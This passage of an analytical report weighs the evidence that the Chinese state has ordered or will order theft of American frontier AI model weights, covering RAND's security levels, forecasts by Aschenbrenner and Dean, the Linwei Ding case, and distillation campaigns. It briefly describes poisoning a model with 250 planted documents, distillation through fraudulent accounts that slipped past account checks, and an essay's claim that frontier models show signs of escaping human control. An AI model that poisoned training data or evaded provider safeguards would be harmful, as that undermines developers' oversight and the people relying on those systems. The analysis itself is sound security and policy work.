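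RAND could leave this out because it was designing defences. It matched the five classes of operation with five security levels, SL1 to SL5, so a system at SL3 can probably stop OC3 operations. RAND assigned each defensive measure to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the route the measure blocks. SL3 calls for two independent layers of defence, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight. At SL4, hardware would also limit the data leaving the system, perhaps to 5 per cent of the size of the weights in a year. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It leaves a company choosing between SL3 and SL5 to decide which operations to expect.

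The experts mostly agreed about the weaker attackers but disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5, the classes that matter for China. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. So r is very uncertain for the attacker most of the warnings are about.

The 2024 study covered only model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* has since applied the same approach to the ideas behind the models. It lists 44 attack routes and uses the same five classes of operation. RAND calls this framework "conditional rather than prescriptive", because it describes the protection a company would probably need against a given class of attacker.

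### Forecasts with a date

The boldest forecast is in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He writes that "we will leak key AGI breakthroughs to the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party) within 12 to 24 months. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people do.

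This forecast concerns what Aschenbrenner calls algorithmic secrets, or methods for building better models. An engineer can memorize a method, but not the weights of a frontier model, which fill terabytes. His evidence mostly shows opportunities for leaks: thousands of people know the secrets, the laboratories hardly check anyone's background, and researchers gossip at parties. This is better evidence that the secrets will leak than that they will reach the CCP, since someone working for China has to collect them. Later in the chapter he makes a weaker, conditional claim that without better security, America "may well" supply China with the breakthroughs. The forecast's 24 months ended in June 2026, but outsiders can hardly check whether it came true, because a conversation at a party leaves no public trace.

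He also expected American laboratories to be years ahead by default, which has not happened. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (June 2026) reported that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-source model, could match models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out tasks on their own. The narrow gap is poor evidence of leaks, though, because good Chinese research or distillation could also explain it.

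In *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of how AI might develop month by month, China steals the weights of a fictional American company's best model in early 2027. Dean (2025) explains the reasoning behind the theft in *Security Forecast*, writing "We model China succeeding". He adapts RAND's security levels, defining each as a 95 per cent chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing the weights in a two-month attempt. His levels, like RAND's, assume an attempt. The attempt itself is part of the story, in which China is about six months behind, merges its AI companies into one national project and fears American sabotage. These motives are plausible, but they aren't evidence that anyone in Beijing has asked for the weights.

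Dean also estimates how many people with access to a company's most important secrets are secretly working for the other side. His estimate rises from five in 1,000 (0.5 per cent) at the end of 2024 to 20 in 2,000 (1 per cent) by the end of 2026. The starting rate roughly matches the share of spies among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project. That share is a rate of actual espionage, which none of the other warnings includes. But those spies worked on a different technology in the 1940s, and mostly for the Soviet Union, so they are weak evidence of what China is ordering today.

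The supplement also includes a poll from an AI security workshop in Berkeley in November 2024. Of 27 participants, 21 agreed that a state would "most likely" steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030, four were neutral and two disagreed. Unlike RAND's questions, this one covers the whole chain, including whether a state orders and attempts the theft. But the 78 per cent agreement can't be read as the probability of theft, because someone who puts the chance at 55 per cent and someone who puts it at 95 per cent would both agree. The question also covers any state, not just China, and people who attend such workshops probably worry about theft more than most.

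Dean's caption presents the strong agreement as a sign that security is weak. That uses a forecast as evidence about capability, the reverse of the more usual confusion, in which capability is used to make a forecast. A participant who thought the defences were fairly good but expected dozens of determined attempts could also have agreed.

### Theft once China's leaders see the value

Situational Awareness is more careful about weights than about secrets. Aschenbrenner thinks stealing GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would not have helped China much. He worries more about the theft of a later model that can do AI research by itself, because the thief could use it to build better models and wipe out an American lead. He expects the "full force" of Chinese espionage "once China begins to truly understand the import of AGI", but concedes that the Chinese Communist Party "probably isn't fully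 AGI-pilled yet", meaning fully convinced of AGI's importance.

The forecast therefore depends on the Chinese government changing its mind. Before that change, p might be low for any particular model, and afterwards Aschenbrenner treats it as close to 1. He writes that AI "will become the #1 priority of every intelligence agency in the world". An unnamed security expert he cites estimated that even after a crash programme by private companies, China would probably still be able to take the weights "if it was their #1 priority". That is an estimate of r, conditional on China giving the theft top priority. Aschenbrenner's claim that agencies will do so concerns p, and he supports it mainly by arguing that AGI would be extremely valuable.

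Aschenbrenner does offer some evidence of intent, citing widespread Chinese industrial espionage and the arrest of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer accused of taking AI secrets for use in China. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026, so that evidence is firmer now than it was in 2024. The chapter also lists many feats by intelligence services and others, from breaking into iPhones to infiltrating an atomic programme whose computers had no internet connection. The atomic programme example is presumably Stuxnet, which was not a Chinese operation. The list is good evidence of what states can do, but several of its entries have nothing to do with what China wants.

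War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) makes a more modest claim from similar evidence. It describes China reaching advanced AGI first as a "very real possibility" and says China "might achieve this through espionage and/or sabotage". It cites a record of Chinese efforts to steal intellectual property, including from firms that build frontier models. That record bears on intent, but it justifies little more than "might" for a theft that has not happened yet.

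### Claims that theft is already under way

Mahmood (2026) goes further in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, that espionage campaigns against the American AI industry are "no doubt underway". He reasons that China has long stolen industrial secrets and that AI companies hold some of the most valuable secrets in the world. He cites Ding's conviction and an earlier case in which a Chinese intelligence officer tried to steal aircraft engine designs. He also cites a Chinese hacking group that, according to OpenAI, has been trying to break into the company since at least 2024.

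This is better evidence of intent than Aschenbrenner had. It suggests that China is very likely spying on the AI industry in general, and for that broad claim "no doubt" is only a slight exaggeration. But none of these cases involved the theft of a frontier model's weights. An intelligence service that wants engineering documents may well want weights too, but it may also decide that they are too hard to steal or that it can easily do without them.

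Mahmood relies on hearsay about stolen weights, writing that insiders "reportedly believe" foreign states regularly steal them. His source is *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), for which the American company Gladstone AI interviewed employees of AI developers. Some described a running joke that their company is the leading Chinese AI laboratory because China is probably spying on all of it. Gladstone AI judges that powers other than China have also "likely penetrated" the laboratories. The employees' suspicions are some evidence of theft, since they may know of incidents that their companies have kept quiet, but Mahmood does not name any stolen model.

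The lack of a public case does not prove the warnings wrong. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. In a small January 2025 poll that Dean cites, participants put the chance that the American government would learn of a theft of weights within a month at only 47 per cent. These are reasons to keep an open mind about past thefts, but they don't make a rumour evidence that one occurred.

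The table compares the claims, and its last column leaves out evidence about skill or weak defences.

| Source | Claim | Verb | Condition | Evidence of intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Operations of a given class succeed at a given step towards theft | "can" | The attacker is trying to steal weights | None; RAND did not ask |
| Situational Awareness, on secrets | Laboratories leak key breakthroughs to China by mid-2026 | "will", later "may well" | Security does not improve | Past industrial espionage; Ding's arrest |
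| Situational Awareness, on weights | China directs its full espionage effort at the laboratories | "should expect" | Chinese leaders grasp the importance of AGI | The same, with a concession that they probably have not yet |
| Dean, scenario | China steals the best American model in early 2027 | "model" | Events follow the scenario | Motives within the story; the rate of spies in the Manhattan Project |
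| Dean, poll | A state steals weights from an American company before 2030 | "will most likely" | None | Opinions of 27 workshop participants |
| War on the Rocks | China gets ahead through espionage or sabotage | "might" | None | Past theft, including from AI firms |
| Mahmood, on the industry | China is spying on AI companies | "no doubt" | None | Two convictions; attempts to hack OpenAI; distillation |
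| Mahmood, on weights | Foreign states regularly steal weights | "reportedly believe" | None | Insiders' suspicions |

### Where capability turns into a forecast

Situational Awareness has the clearest example of turning a claim about capability into a forecast. Google DeepMind had published a scale of security levels, matched to RAND's, and admitted that its own security was at the lowest level. Aschenbrenner concludes that if AGI arrived soon, "we'd literally deliver it to terrorist groups and every crazy dictator out there". But a security level describes only which attackers a company could withstand, so he has set p and q to 1 for every dictator and terrorist group. He was probably exaggerating for effect, despite the word "literally".

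He also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who writes that Chinese penetration of the laboratories "would be trivially easy", for example by bribing cleaners to plug devices into laptops. Andreessen's "own assumption" is that the laboratories "are fully penetrated" and that China downloads their research and code every night. His only argument for this assumption in the passage is that the theft would be easy.

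Mahmood reasons similarly about sabotage. An attacker can "poison" a model by planting harmful text in its training data. Mahmood describes one Western researcher who did this to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek at almost no cost, and another study in which researchers needed only 250 documents to poison a model with 13 billion parameters, or learned numbers. He then writes that "we must assume" that Chinese operatives will try this against American laboratories, and that "the available evidence suggests that they will succeed". The experiments are good evidence that poisoning can work. Mahmood acknowledges that he is assuming the attempt, but he then includes it in a forecast.

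Writers who cite RAND directly tend to avoid this mistake. Aschenbrenner calls RAND's study the best public resource on protecting weights and uses it to list the measures a laboratory would need. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites it for what a company might have to do to stop attackers of different abilities. Dean uses RAND's classes and levels, but the assumption that someone attempts an attack comes from his own scenario. All three keep RAND's condition, probably because writers who are listing defences have little reason to predict an attack. Writers make the mistake when they infer what a laboratory's enemies will do from the laboratory's weakness.

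Official warnings about AI and hacking could encourage the same mistake. In June 2026, according to Axios, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models were only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Better hacking tools would raise r for any thief. They might also raise q, because a service is more likely to act on an order when the operation is cheap, but they would not be evidence that anyone had given the order.

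Mahmood seems to recognise that the evidence about Beijing's aims is incomplete. He recommends a National Intelligence Estimate on Chinese AI that would examine how far the state supports theft and what China's leaders intend. The request is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with his advice to view the thefts as a "coordinated campaign", since calling them that assumes an answer to both questions.

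## What China's past acquisitions show about its intent

Chinese intelligence officers, engineers and companies have all taken American technology without permission. Each case is evidence that somebody wanted the technology enough to take it, but an analyst has to establish who acted, on whose orders and for what purpose before inferring what the Chinese state intends. State hackers carried out several of the older cases. The recent AI cases mostly involve companies, though one involves an engineer with a start-up.

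### Aurora and the 2015 agreement

In January 2010 Google announced that hackers in China had broken into its network the month before, stolen intellectual property, and attacked at least twenty other large companies. McAfee, a security company, named the campaign Operation Aurora and found that the hackers had gone after the systems where companies store their source code. Google believed that one main aim was to read the email of Chinese human rights activists. In 2013 American officials told *The Washington Post* that the hackers had also reached a database of court-ordered surveillance. It could have shown Chinese intelligence which of its agents the FBI was watching.

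A business rival might want Google's source code, but it would have little use for activists' email or a list of people under surveillance. The choice of targets is therefore good evidence that the hackers were working for a state. The public evidence that Chinese leaders ordered the attack is much weaker. A leaked American diplomatic cable quoted a well-connected Chinese source who said that Li Changchun, a member of the Communist Party's highest committee, had directed it. Later in 2010, the source told *The New York Times* that Li had overseen a campaign against Google's business in China, but did not know who had done the hacking.

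In May 2014, American prosecutors charged five officers of the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, with hacking companies such as Westinghouse, which was building nuclear power plants in China. In September 2015, with American sanctions looming, President Xi Jinping agreed with President Obama that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the cyber theft of trade secrets to give its companies a competitive advantage. Shortly before, Xi had told *The Wall Street Journal* that his government did not steal commercial secrets or encourage companies to do so. The agreement did not cover spying for national security, so it would not clearly forbid stealing an AI model for military use.

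Known intrusions by Chinese groups fell, but the security company FireEye, which tracked 72 such groups, dated the start of the fall to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. It cited Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and American pressure as likely causes. A military reform could hardly have reduced the hacking so much if freelancers had done most of it, so the fall suggests that the state controlled a large part of the activity. Some of the fall may not be real, because security companies miss more intrusions when hackers hide better.

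By November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, had said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. The next month prosecutors charged two members of the hacking group APT10, alleging that the two had worked with a regional bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. The group had broken into companies that run other firms' computer systems and used that access to reach those firms.

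The case of Xu Yanjun, an officer of the same ministry, is more specific. Xu cultivated an engineer at GE Aviation, an American maker of jet engines, and asked him for information about the company's composite fan blades. Belgian police arrested Xu in 2018 when he travelled to meet the engineer, and an American jury convicted him in 2021 of attempting to steal trade secrets and of economic espionage offences. The public therefore knows both the service involved and the component its officer wanted, which is about as close as outsiders usually get to seeing what an intelligence service has told its officers to collect.

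### What Linwei Ding stole, and for whom

The Ding case concerns AI directly, and warnings about stolen weights often cite it. Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on its supercomputing data centres. From the spring of 2022 he copied text from internal documents into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Courthouse News Service's *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports a total of 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. The documents described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. A competitor could have used them to build a computer for training frontier models, but they did not include any model's weights.

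According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* (2026), Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up by June 2022, and by early 2023 he was founding his own company in China. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In late 2023 he applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to the international level. Prosecutors also presented evidence that he meant to work with two entities controlled by the Chinese government.

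In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official, Roman Rozhavsky, said Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government", but the jury did not have to find that he had. Before the trial, Ding argued that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Courthouse News Service reported that Judge Vince Chhabria replied that the espionage statute has no such requirement. It is enough that the thief intends or knows his crime will benefit a foreign government. Even the original verdict was therefore a finding about Ding's intent and could not show what anyone in the Chinese government intended.

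In August Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts and upheld the theft counts. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports his finding that prosecutors had too little evidence that Ding intended or knew he would benefit China's government. Ding had finished uploading the files by April 2023, but the evidence of his plans to work with state entities came from that September and later. Prosecutors argued that a jury could reasonably conclude he had planned the partnership since May 2022, but the judge was not persuaded. In a statement reproduced in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he said there was no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, and that the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to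 make money off the Chinese government".

A criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, but an intelligence analyst can work with less and could still think it fairly likely that Ding had hoped for state money from the beginning. Courts also fail to reach the question of state involvement for many reasons. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* notes that in July 2026 the Justice Department permanently dropped charges against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, after 15 years. But in Ding's case, a lower standard of proof would not be enough to show state direction, because an engineer can hope to sell something to a government without having received an order from it.

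In October 2026 the American government sanctioned five Chinese entities over the theft. VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) lists them as Ding's start-up, the venture capital firm MiraclePlus and three partnerships connected with that firm. None of the five is a government agency, which fits this account. Ding was sentenced to one year in prison less a day, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026), and he is appealing against the theft conviction.

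The ruling weakens the warnings that treat Ding's case as evidence of a state campaign. The case is still good evidence that an insider can copy thousands of pages from a leading AI company over a year and can expect to find investors in China. It belongs among the thefts that nobody ordered, which have to be counted separately from the chain of probabilities, p × q × r.

The Chinese state plays a part in such thefts by offering rewards. According to the Justice Department's summary, the indictment describes talent programmes that give researchers salaries, funds and laboratory space in exchange for passing on what they have learned abroad. Much of that exchange is legal, and many countries try to attract their scientists home. Through such programmes, the government indicates what kind of knowledge it wants and leaves engineers to decide what to bring. The programmes are evidence of a lasting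 demand for foreign technology and may encourage theft, but they do not require any official to choose a target.

Prosecutors use different language when they believe they can show an order. The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese national charged with acting as unregistered foreign agent in US* reports that they accuse Di Jin of gathering intelligence "at the direction of" the Ministry of State Security from 2022 to September 2026. The allegation is unproven and does not involve model weights, but it names the service that allegedly gave the instructions.

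### Chinese companies and American models

Distillation has produced accusations on a much larger scale, and these do concern frontier models. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, said that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had sent Claude more than 16 million requests through over 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, commercial middlemen ran networks of accounts and mixed the companies' requests with unrelated ones to make the pattern harder to spot. One network had more than 20,000 accounts running at once. When Anthropic banned some, others replaced them within hours.

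OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' answers and found ways around its access restrictions. Google reported similar attempts on its Gemini models. In June Anthropic added an accusation against the Chinese technology group Alibaba that was larger than the first three combined. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the think tank SCSP, collects Anthropic's figures.

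| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was reportedly after |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million | Software engineering and long tasks that a model carries out on its own |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning and the use of software tools |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, and grades for its own model's answers |

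SCSP cautions that these counts are Anthropic's own and cover different periods. If they are roughly right, they show companies trying to improve the products they sell. When a new version of Claude was released, MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half of its traffic to it within a day, as one would expect of a firm following a competitor closely.

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, sent federal agencies a memo about these campaigns. News coverage blurred whom he was accusing. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* says that Kratsios accused "mostly China-based actors", but its opening sentence calls them "China-backed" and its headline names China itself as the accused. Unlike "China-based", which describes only where the actors are, "China-backed" suggests that the state supports them, for which the article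 gives no evidence. A reader who saw only the headline would reasonably think that the White House had accused the Chinese government of running the campaigns.

In September, NSA, CISA and the FBI published the fullest official account, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies name six companies: the four that Anthropic had accused, plus StepFun and Z.AI. They describe distillation as the core of these companies' AI development and say the companies took billions of tokens (pieces of text) from American models. They judge that this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness".

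### The dates in the advisory

Some of the agencies' claims about DeepSeek cannot be right as written. They say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 the company distilled twelve American models to train its V3 and R1 models. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The twelve include Claude 3.7 (released in February 2025), GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the end of September 2025), none of which can have helped to train the original V3 or R1.

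Later versions may explain part of this. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, and released V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. The spring updates could have used answers from Claude 3.7, and V3.2 could have used answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the period the agencies give ends before GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 existed, so they probably either put the end of the campaign too early or combined records from different periods.

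The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot AI distilled, which is odd because OpenAI lets anyone download and use that model's weights.

None of this casts much doubt on the main accusation, since three American companies had reported distillation before the agencies did. But it does mean the list can't serve as proof that the R1 released in January 2025 was copied from those twelve models. It is also a reason to be careful with statements in the advisory that outsiders cannot check against a release date, such as the judgement about the Chinese government. The agencies make that judgement twice without saying what it is based on.

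### Why awareness is not direction

A government that knows what a company is doing may approve, disapprove or not care. In 2012 Jason Healey of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, drew up a ten-step scale of a state's responsibility for cyber attacks by others. At the third step, the government knows about the attacks and chooses not to act. At the fourth it encourages the attackers, and at the seventh it orders the attack. If the agencies are right that Beijing knows about the companies' distillation, and if Beijing has chosen not to stop it, distillation reaches the third step. Public subsidies for AI might count as encouragement, which would take it to the fourth. The agencies do not claim that Beijing ordered the distillation, as the seventh step would require.

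Awareness would be useful evidence of an order if a government that had given no order would probably not have known. That is hard to believe here. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said publicly in early 2025 that there was "substantial evidence" of DeepSeek distilling OpenAI's models, so any Chinese official who followed the news had heard the accusation. Suppose that a government which ordered the distillation would certainly know about it, and that one which did not would know nine times in ten. The ratio between the two is then

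1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11

If an analyst put the chance of an order at 20 per cent and then learned for certain that Beijing knew, they should raise it to about 22 per cent. The agencies say only that Beijing "likely" knew, which means a 55 to 80 per cent chance on ODNI's scale, so the evidence is even weaker.

There is better evidence that Beijing tolerates distillation. Anthropic dates Alibaba's campaign from 22 April to 5 June 2026. It began a day before the White House memo and continued for six weeks afterwards, averaging about 640,000 exchanges a day. The Chinese government has great power over companies such as Alibaba, so it could probably have stopped distillation after the White House complained if it had wanted to. However, it may not have known about this particular campaign.

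The Chinese military's use of DeepSeek's models does not by itself show that the state was behind the distillation, because DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, and an army can adopt a successful model without having ordered anyone to train it. Just Security cites dozens of PLA contracts for systems built on the models, and quotes American officials who say that the company "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. That is a serious claim about DeepSeek's relations with the state. But according to SCSP, the documented cases of Chinese government use cluster in 2025 and 2026, after R1 had shown how good DeepSeek's models were. The government therefore seems more likely to have adopted a product that worked than to have commissioned it, though a secret arrangement could have come first.

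The Chinese government's public response does little to show whether it told companies to distill American AI models. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported in September 2026 that China had warned of "countermeasures" if America tried to constrain its AI models. Beijing would have reason to defend some of its most successful technology companies whether or not it had given such an instruction. Its general position has been the one Xi took in 2015, that the state neither steals commercial secrets nor encourages others to.

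### Why querying a model is not stealing its weights

Even an order to distill would differ from an order to steal weights. A company that distills a model needs its own chips and engineers, and has to keep its access to the model for as long as it wants new answers. The result is an imitation that is better at some tasks than others. The company can imitate only models that the developer lets customers use.

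A thief who copies the weights gets the model itself, and could take one that the developer has not released and may never release. The thief has to break into the developer's systems or recruit an insider, then move terabytes of data out undetected. Running 20,000 false accounts takes persistence and some skill at evading a company's checks on its customers, but it does not show whether the same people could steal weights. An intelligence service would also be more likely to attempt the theft than a firm that makes chatbots.

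The legal position is different too. Copying weights from a company's servers would plainly be trade-secret theft. Distillation through false accounts breaks the seller's terms and may break laws against unauthorised access, but Just Security calls it a "novel question" whether a model's answers can be trade secrets. It proposes sanctioning the companies in stages, with clear conditions for lifting the sanctions, in the hope that the companies will change their conduct. That approach makes most sense if the companies are deciding for themselves.

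Distillation shows that Chinese companies badly want the capabilities of American models. It is much weaker evidence that a Chinese intelligence service has orders to steal the weights, and it could even be a reason not to steal them, since the companies already get part of the benefit without a break-in.

### Whether a state has stolen frontier weights

By early December 2026 no government or AI company had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen the weights of a frontier model. Weights have leaked in other ways that did not require a hacking team. In March 2023 somebody posted Meta's first Llama model online soon after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral blamed an employee of one of its customers.

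*The New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives believed that he was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, and they did not tell the public or the FBI. The episode supports both sides of the argument about unreported theft, because it shows that an AI company can keep quiet about a serious intrusion for more than a year and that an intrusion at a frontier laboratory need not be the work of China.

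The attempt to hack OpenAI in 2024 is the closest publicly known case to a state operation against a frontier laboratory. OpenAI said that a suspected Chinese group called SweetSpecter had posed as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem and emailed employees malicious attachments. The security company Proofpoint, which had described the campaign that May, found fewer than ten targets, all apparently connected with a single leading American AI organisation. The attackers had therefore chosen the organisation, and probably the individuals, which is much more specific than a general interest in American technology.

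The attachments carried a program that would have let the hackers control an infected computer and read its files. They might have been looking for a way to reach the model weights, but research plans, source code or information about ChatGPT's users would also have interested a Chinese intelligence service. Proofpoint thought the hackers might be after non-public information about generative AI, but did not confidently link them to a particular state aim. OpenAI said it had blocked the emails sent to staff's work addresses, so nobody can infer the aim from what the hackers did next.

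### From a general will to a specific order

The older cases leave little doubt that the Chinese state is willing to steal foreign technology. American prosecutors have accused both PLA officers and the Ministry of State Security of doing so, and a jury convicted Xu. The attempt on OpenAI makes it likely that the state is willing to steal from AI companies too. But a simple calculation shows that this general record adds little evidence about whether anyone has ordered an intelligence service to take a particular model's weights.

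Let g be the chance that the Chinese state is willing to steal American AI technology, and t the chance that, if it is willing, it orders a service to take the weights of a given model within the next two years. If a state that is unwilling never gives such an order, the tasking term in the chain is

p = g × t

Suppose an analyst puts g at 95 per cent and t at 20 per cent, so that p is 19 per cent. News of another Chinese theft, of chip designs for example, might persuade him to raise g to 99 per cent. If the news does not affect t, p rises only to 19.8 per cent. Even certainty about g would raise p only to 20 per cent.

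News about t can matter far more. If an informant reported that a service had asked for that model's weights, and the analyst raised t to 80 per cent, p would rise to 76 per cent with g unchanged. In Xu's case the evidence included an intelligence officer's interest in one company's fan blades. Nobody has yet published an equivalent request for a frontier model's weights.

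## Whether theft follows once models become valuable enough

People who expect China to steal a frontier model have an explanation for why no order to do so has come to light: until recently the weights were not worth the trouble. They predict that this will change as models improve. Written out as an argument, their forecast has five steps:

1. An American model becomes strategically valuable, so that a state with its weights would have a real advantage over a state without them.
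2. The Chinese government recognises this.
3. Somebody with authority orders an intelligence service to take the weights.
4. The service makes an attempt.
5. The attempt succeeds.

The probability of theft is p × q × r, where p is the chance that someone orders it, q is the chance that the order leads to an attempt, and r is the chance that the attempt succeeds. The models' value and recognition of that value are reasons to expect p to rise over time. The claim that theft will follow once models are valuable enough implies that each step is very likely to lead to the next. The evidence is much better for some of these links than for others.

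### What makes a model worth stealing

The fullest public account of China's motives for stealing AI is Andrew Lohn's *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026). Lohn, who leads a team on AI and hacking at Georgetown University, told a commission that advises the US Congress on China that these motives had been limited until recently. He said they were growing because the best models had begun to give their users a tactical advantage, especially in hacking. In 2025, an AI system from the company XBow found more software flaws than any human on a leaderboard for people who report them.

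Lohn's main example is Mythos, a model that Anthropic used to find flaws in important software that experts had missed for years. Anthropic at first gave access only to organisations it trusted. Anyone can pay to test an ordinary model, but Lohn argued that if China wanted to know what Mythos could do, "they have to steal it". He added that companies with such models hold lists of thousands of unfixed flaws, which makes the companies even more attractive to spies.

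"Have to" is too strong, because a Chinese service could recruit somebody at one of the trusted organisations and try Mythos through that person's account. Anthropic also later released a weaker version to the public (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). But Lohn is right that withholding a model removes the easiest ways of learning from it, including distillation, and so increases the incentive to steal it. The lists of flaws are also worth stealing, and are easier to take because a list fits in a small file. A break-in at Anthropic would therefore not show that the intruders wanted the weights.

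The value of stolen weights also depends on what the thief could get without stealing. Chinese companies publish the weights of very good models, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated how far these trail the best closed ones. For each open model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high on an index of AI capability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average gap since January at four months. The gap was smaller on another index. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported in October that the model had outscored several leading American models and trailed only Claude Opus 5.5.

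A three-month gap between Chinese models and the best public models makes a public model a poor target for theft. In RAND's classification, a standard operation by a leading state service takes about a year. If a service set out today to steal the best public model and the gap stayed the same, Chinese engineers would match that model about nine months before the operation finished. The service would do better to take whatever model was newest when it reached the weights, but it would still gain only about three months.

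That calculation understates the value of models the public cannot use. Raschka compares public models and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The gap in hacking can also be larger than the gap in general scores. Webster cites an analysis by the American and British governments that rated top Chinese models significantly behind American ones in offensive cyber skills. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits, the programs that take advantage of a flaw, before it published the weights. The Chinese state could presumably ask Moonshot for the earlier version, though, which would be much easier than stealing a model from Anthropic.

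Chinese hackers already get useful help from Chinese models. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes research by the Taiwanese security company TeamT5, which observed Chinese state-linked groups more than double their attacks after they handed some of the work to DeepSeek and other open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October the Chinese open model GLM 5.3 turned published fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users had received the fixes. Such models reduce the need to steal one but don't eliminate it, because an intelligence service that can exploit known flaws would still want to find unknown ones.

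The argument for value is therefore strong for a withheld model that is much better at hacking or AI research than anything available in China, and fairly weak for a model on general sale. Even three months would be a long time for some purposes. For example, a military that alone knew of a serious flaw in its enemy's communications could do great damage before anyone fixed it.

### Whether Beijing sees the value

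In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that Chinese leaders probably did not yet grasp the importance of AGI. There is now more evidence that they take advanced AI seriously. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's (2026) essay *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*. The essay calls AI a strategic technology that is reshaping the balance of power between countries. It also warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival.

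According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in so authoritative an outlet. The same post cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy. The essay is also mainly concerned with danger rather than advantage. An official who fears that frontier models may escape control has reason to study one, but also reason to be wary of running a stolen one.

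*Working Together to Build a Just and Reasonable Global AI Governance System* (Qiushi Online, 2026) recommends shared safety research and international cooperation, starting with uncontroversial subjects such as disaster relief. These recommendations are almost no evidence against an order to steal model weights, because no government would announce such an order in a journal.

Chinese officials' actions also show that they recognise the value of advanced AI. In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those whose export China bans or restricts. Rong (2026), in *No Escape*, a Chinese magazine article on the proposal, reports that the restrictions would cover the core technology of any model that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the ten best in the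 world. Rong also describes how the government blocked Meta from buying Manus, a company whose AI agent was developed in China, in a deal worth at least $2 billion.

But that recognition does not show that they want to steal it. The United States also restricts exports of AI technology, and a government would want to keep its best technology at home whether or not it planned to take anyone else's. So the two probabilities in the odds formula from the Cold War cases are nearly equal, and the fraction is close to 1. The controls may even reflect confidence. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes Chinese analysts who say their country once relied on imported technology but now exports it as well.

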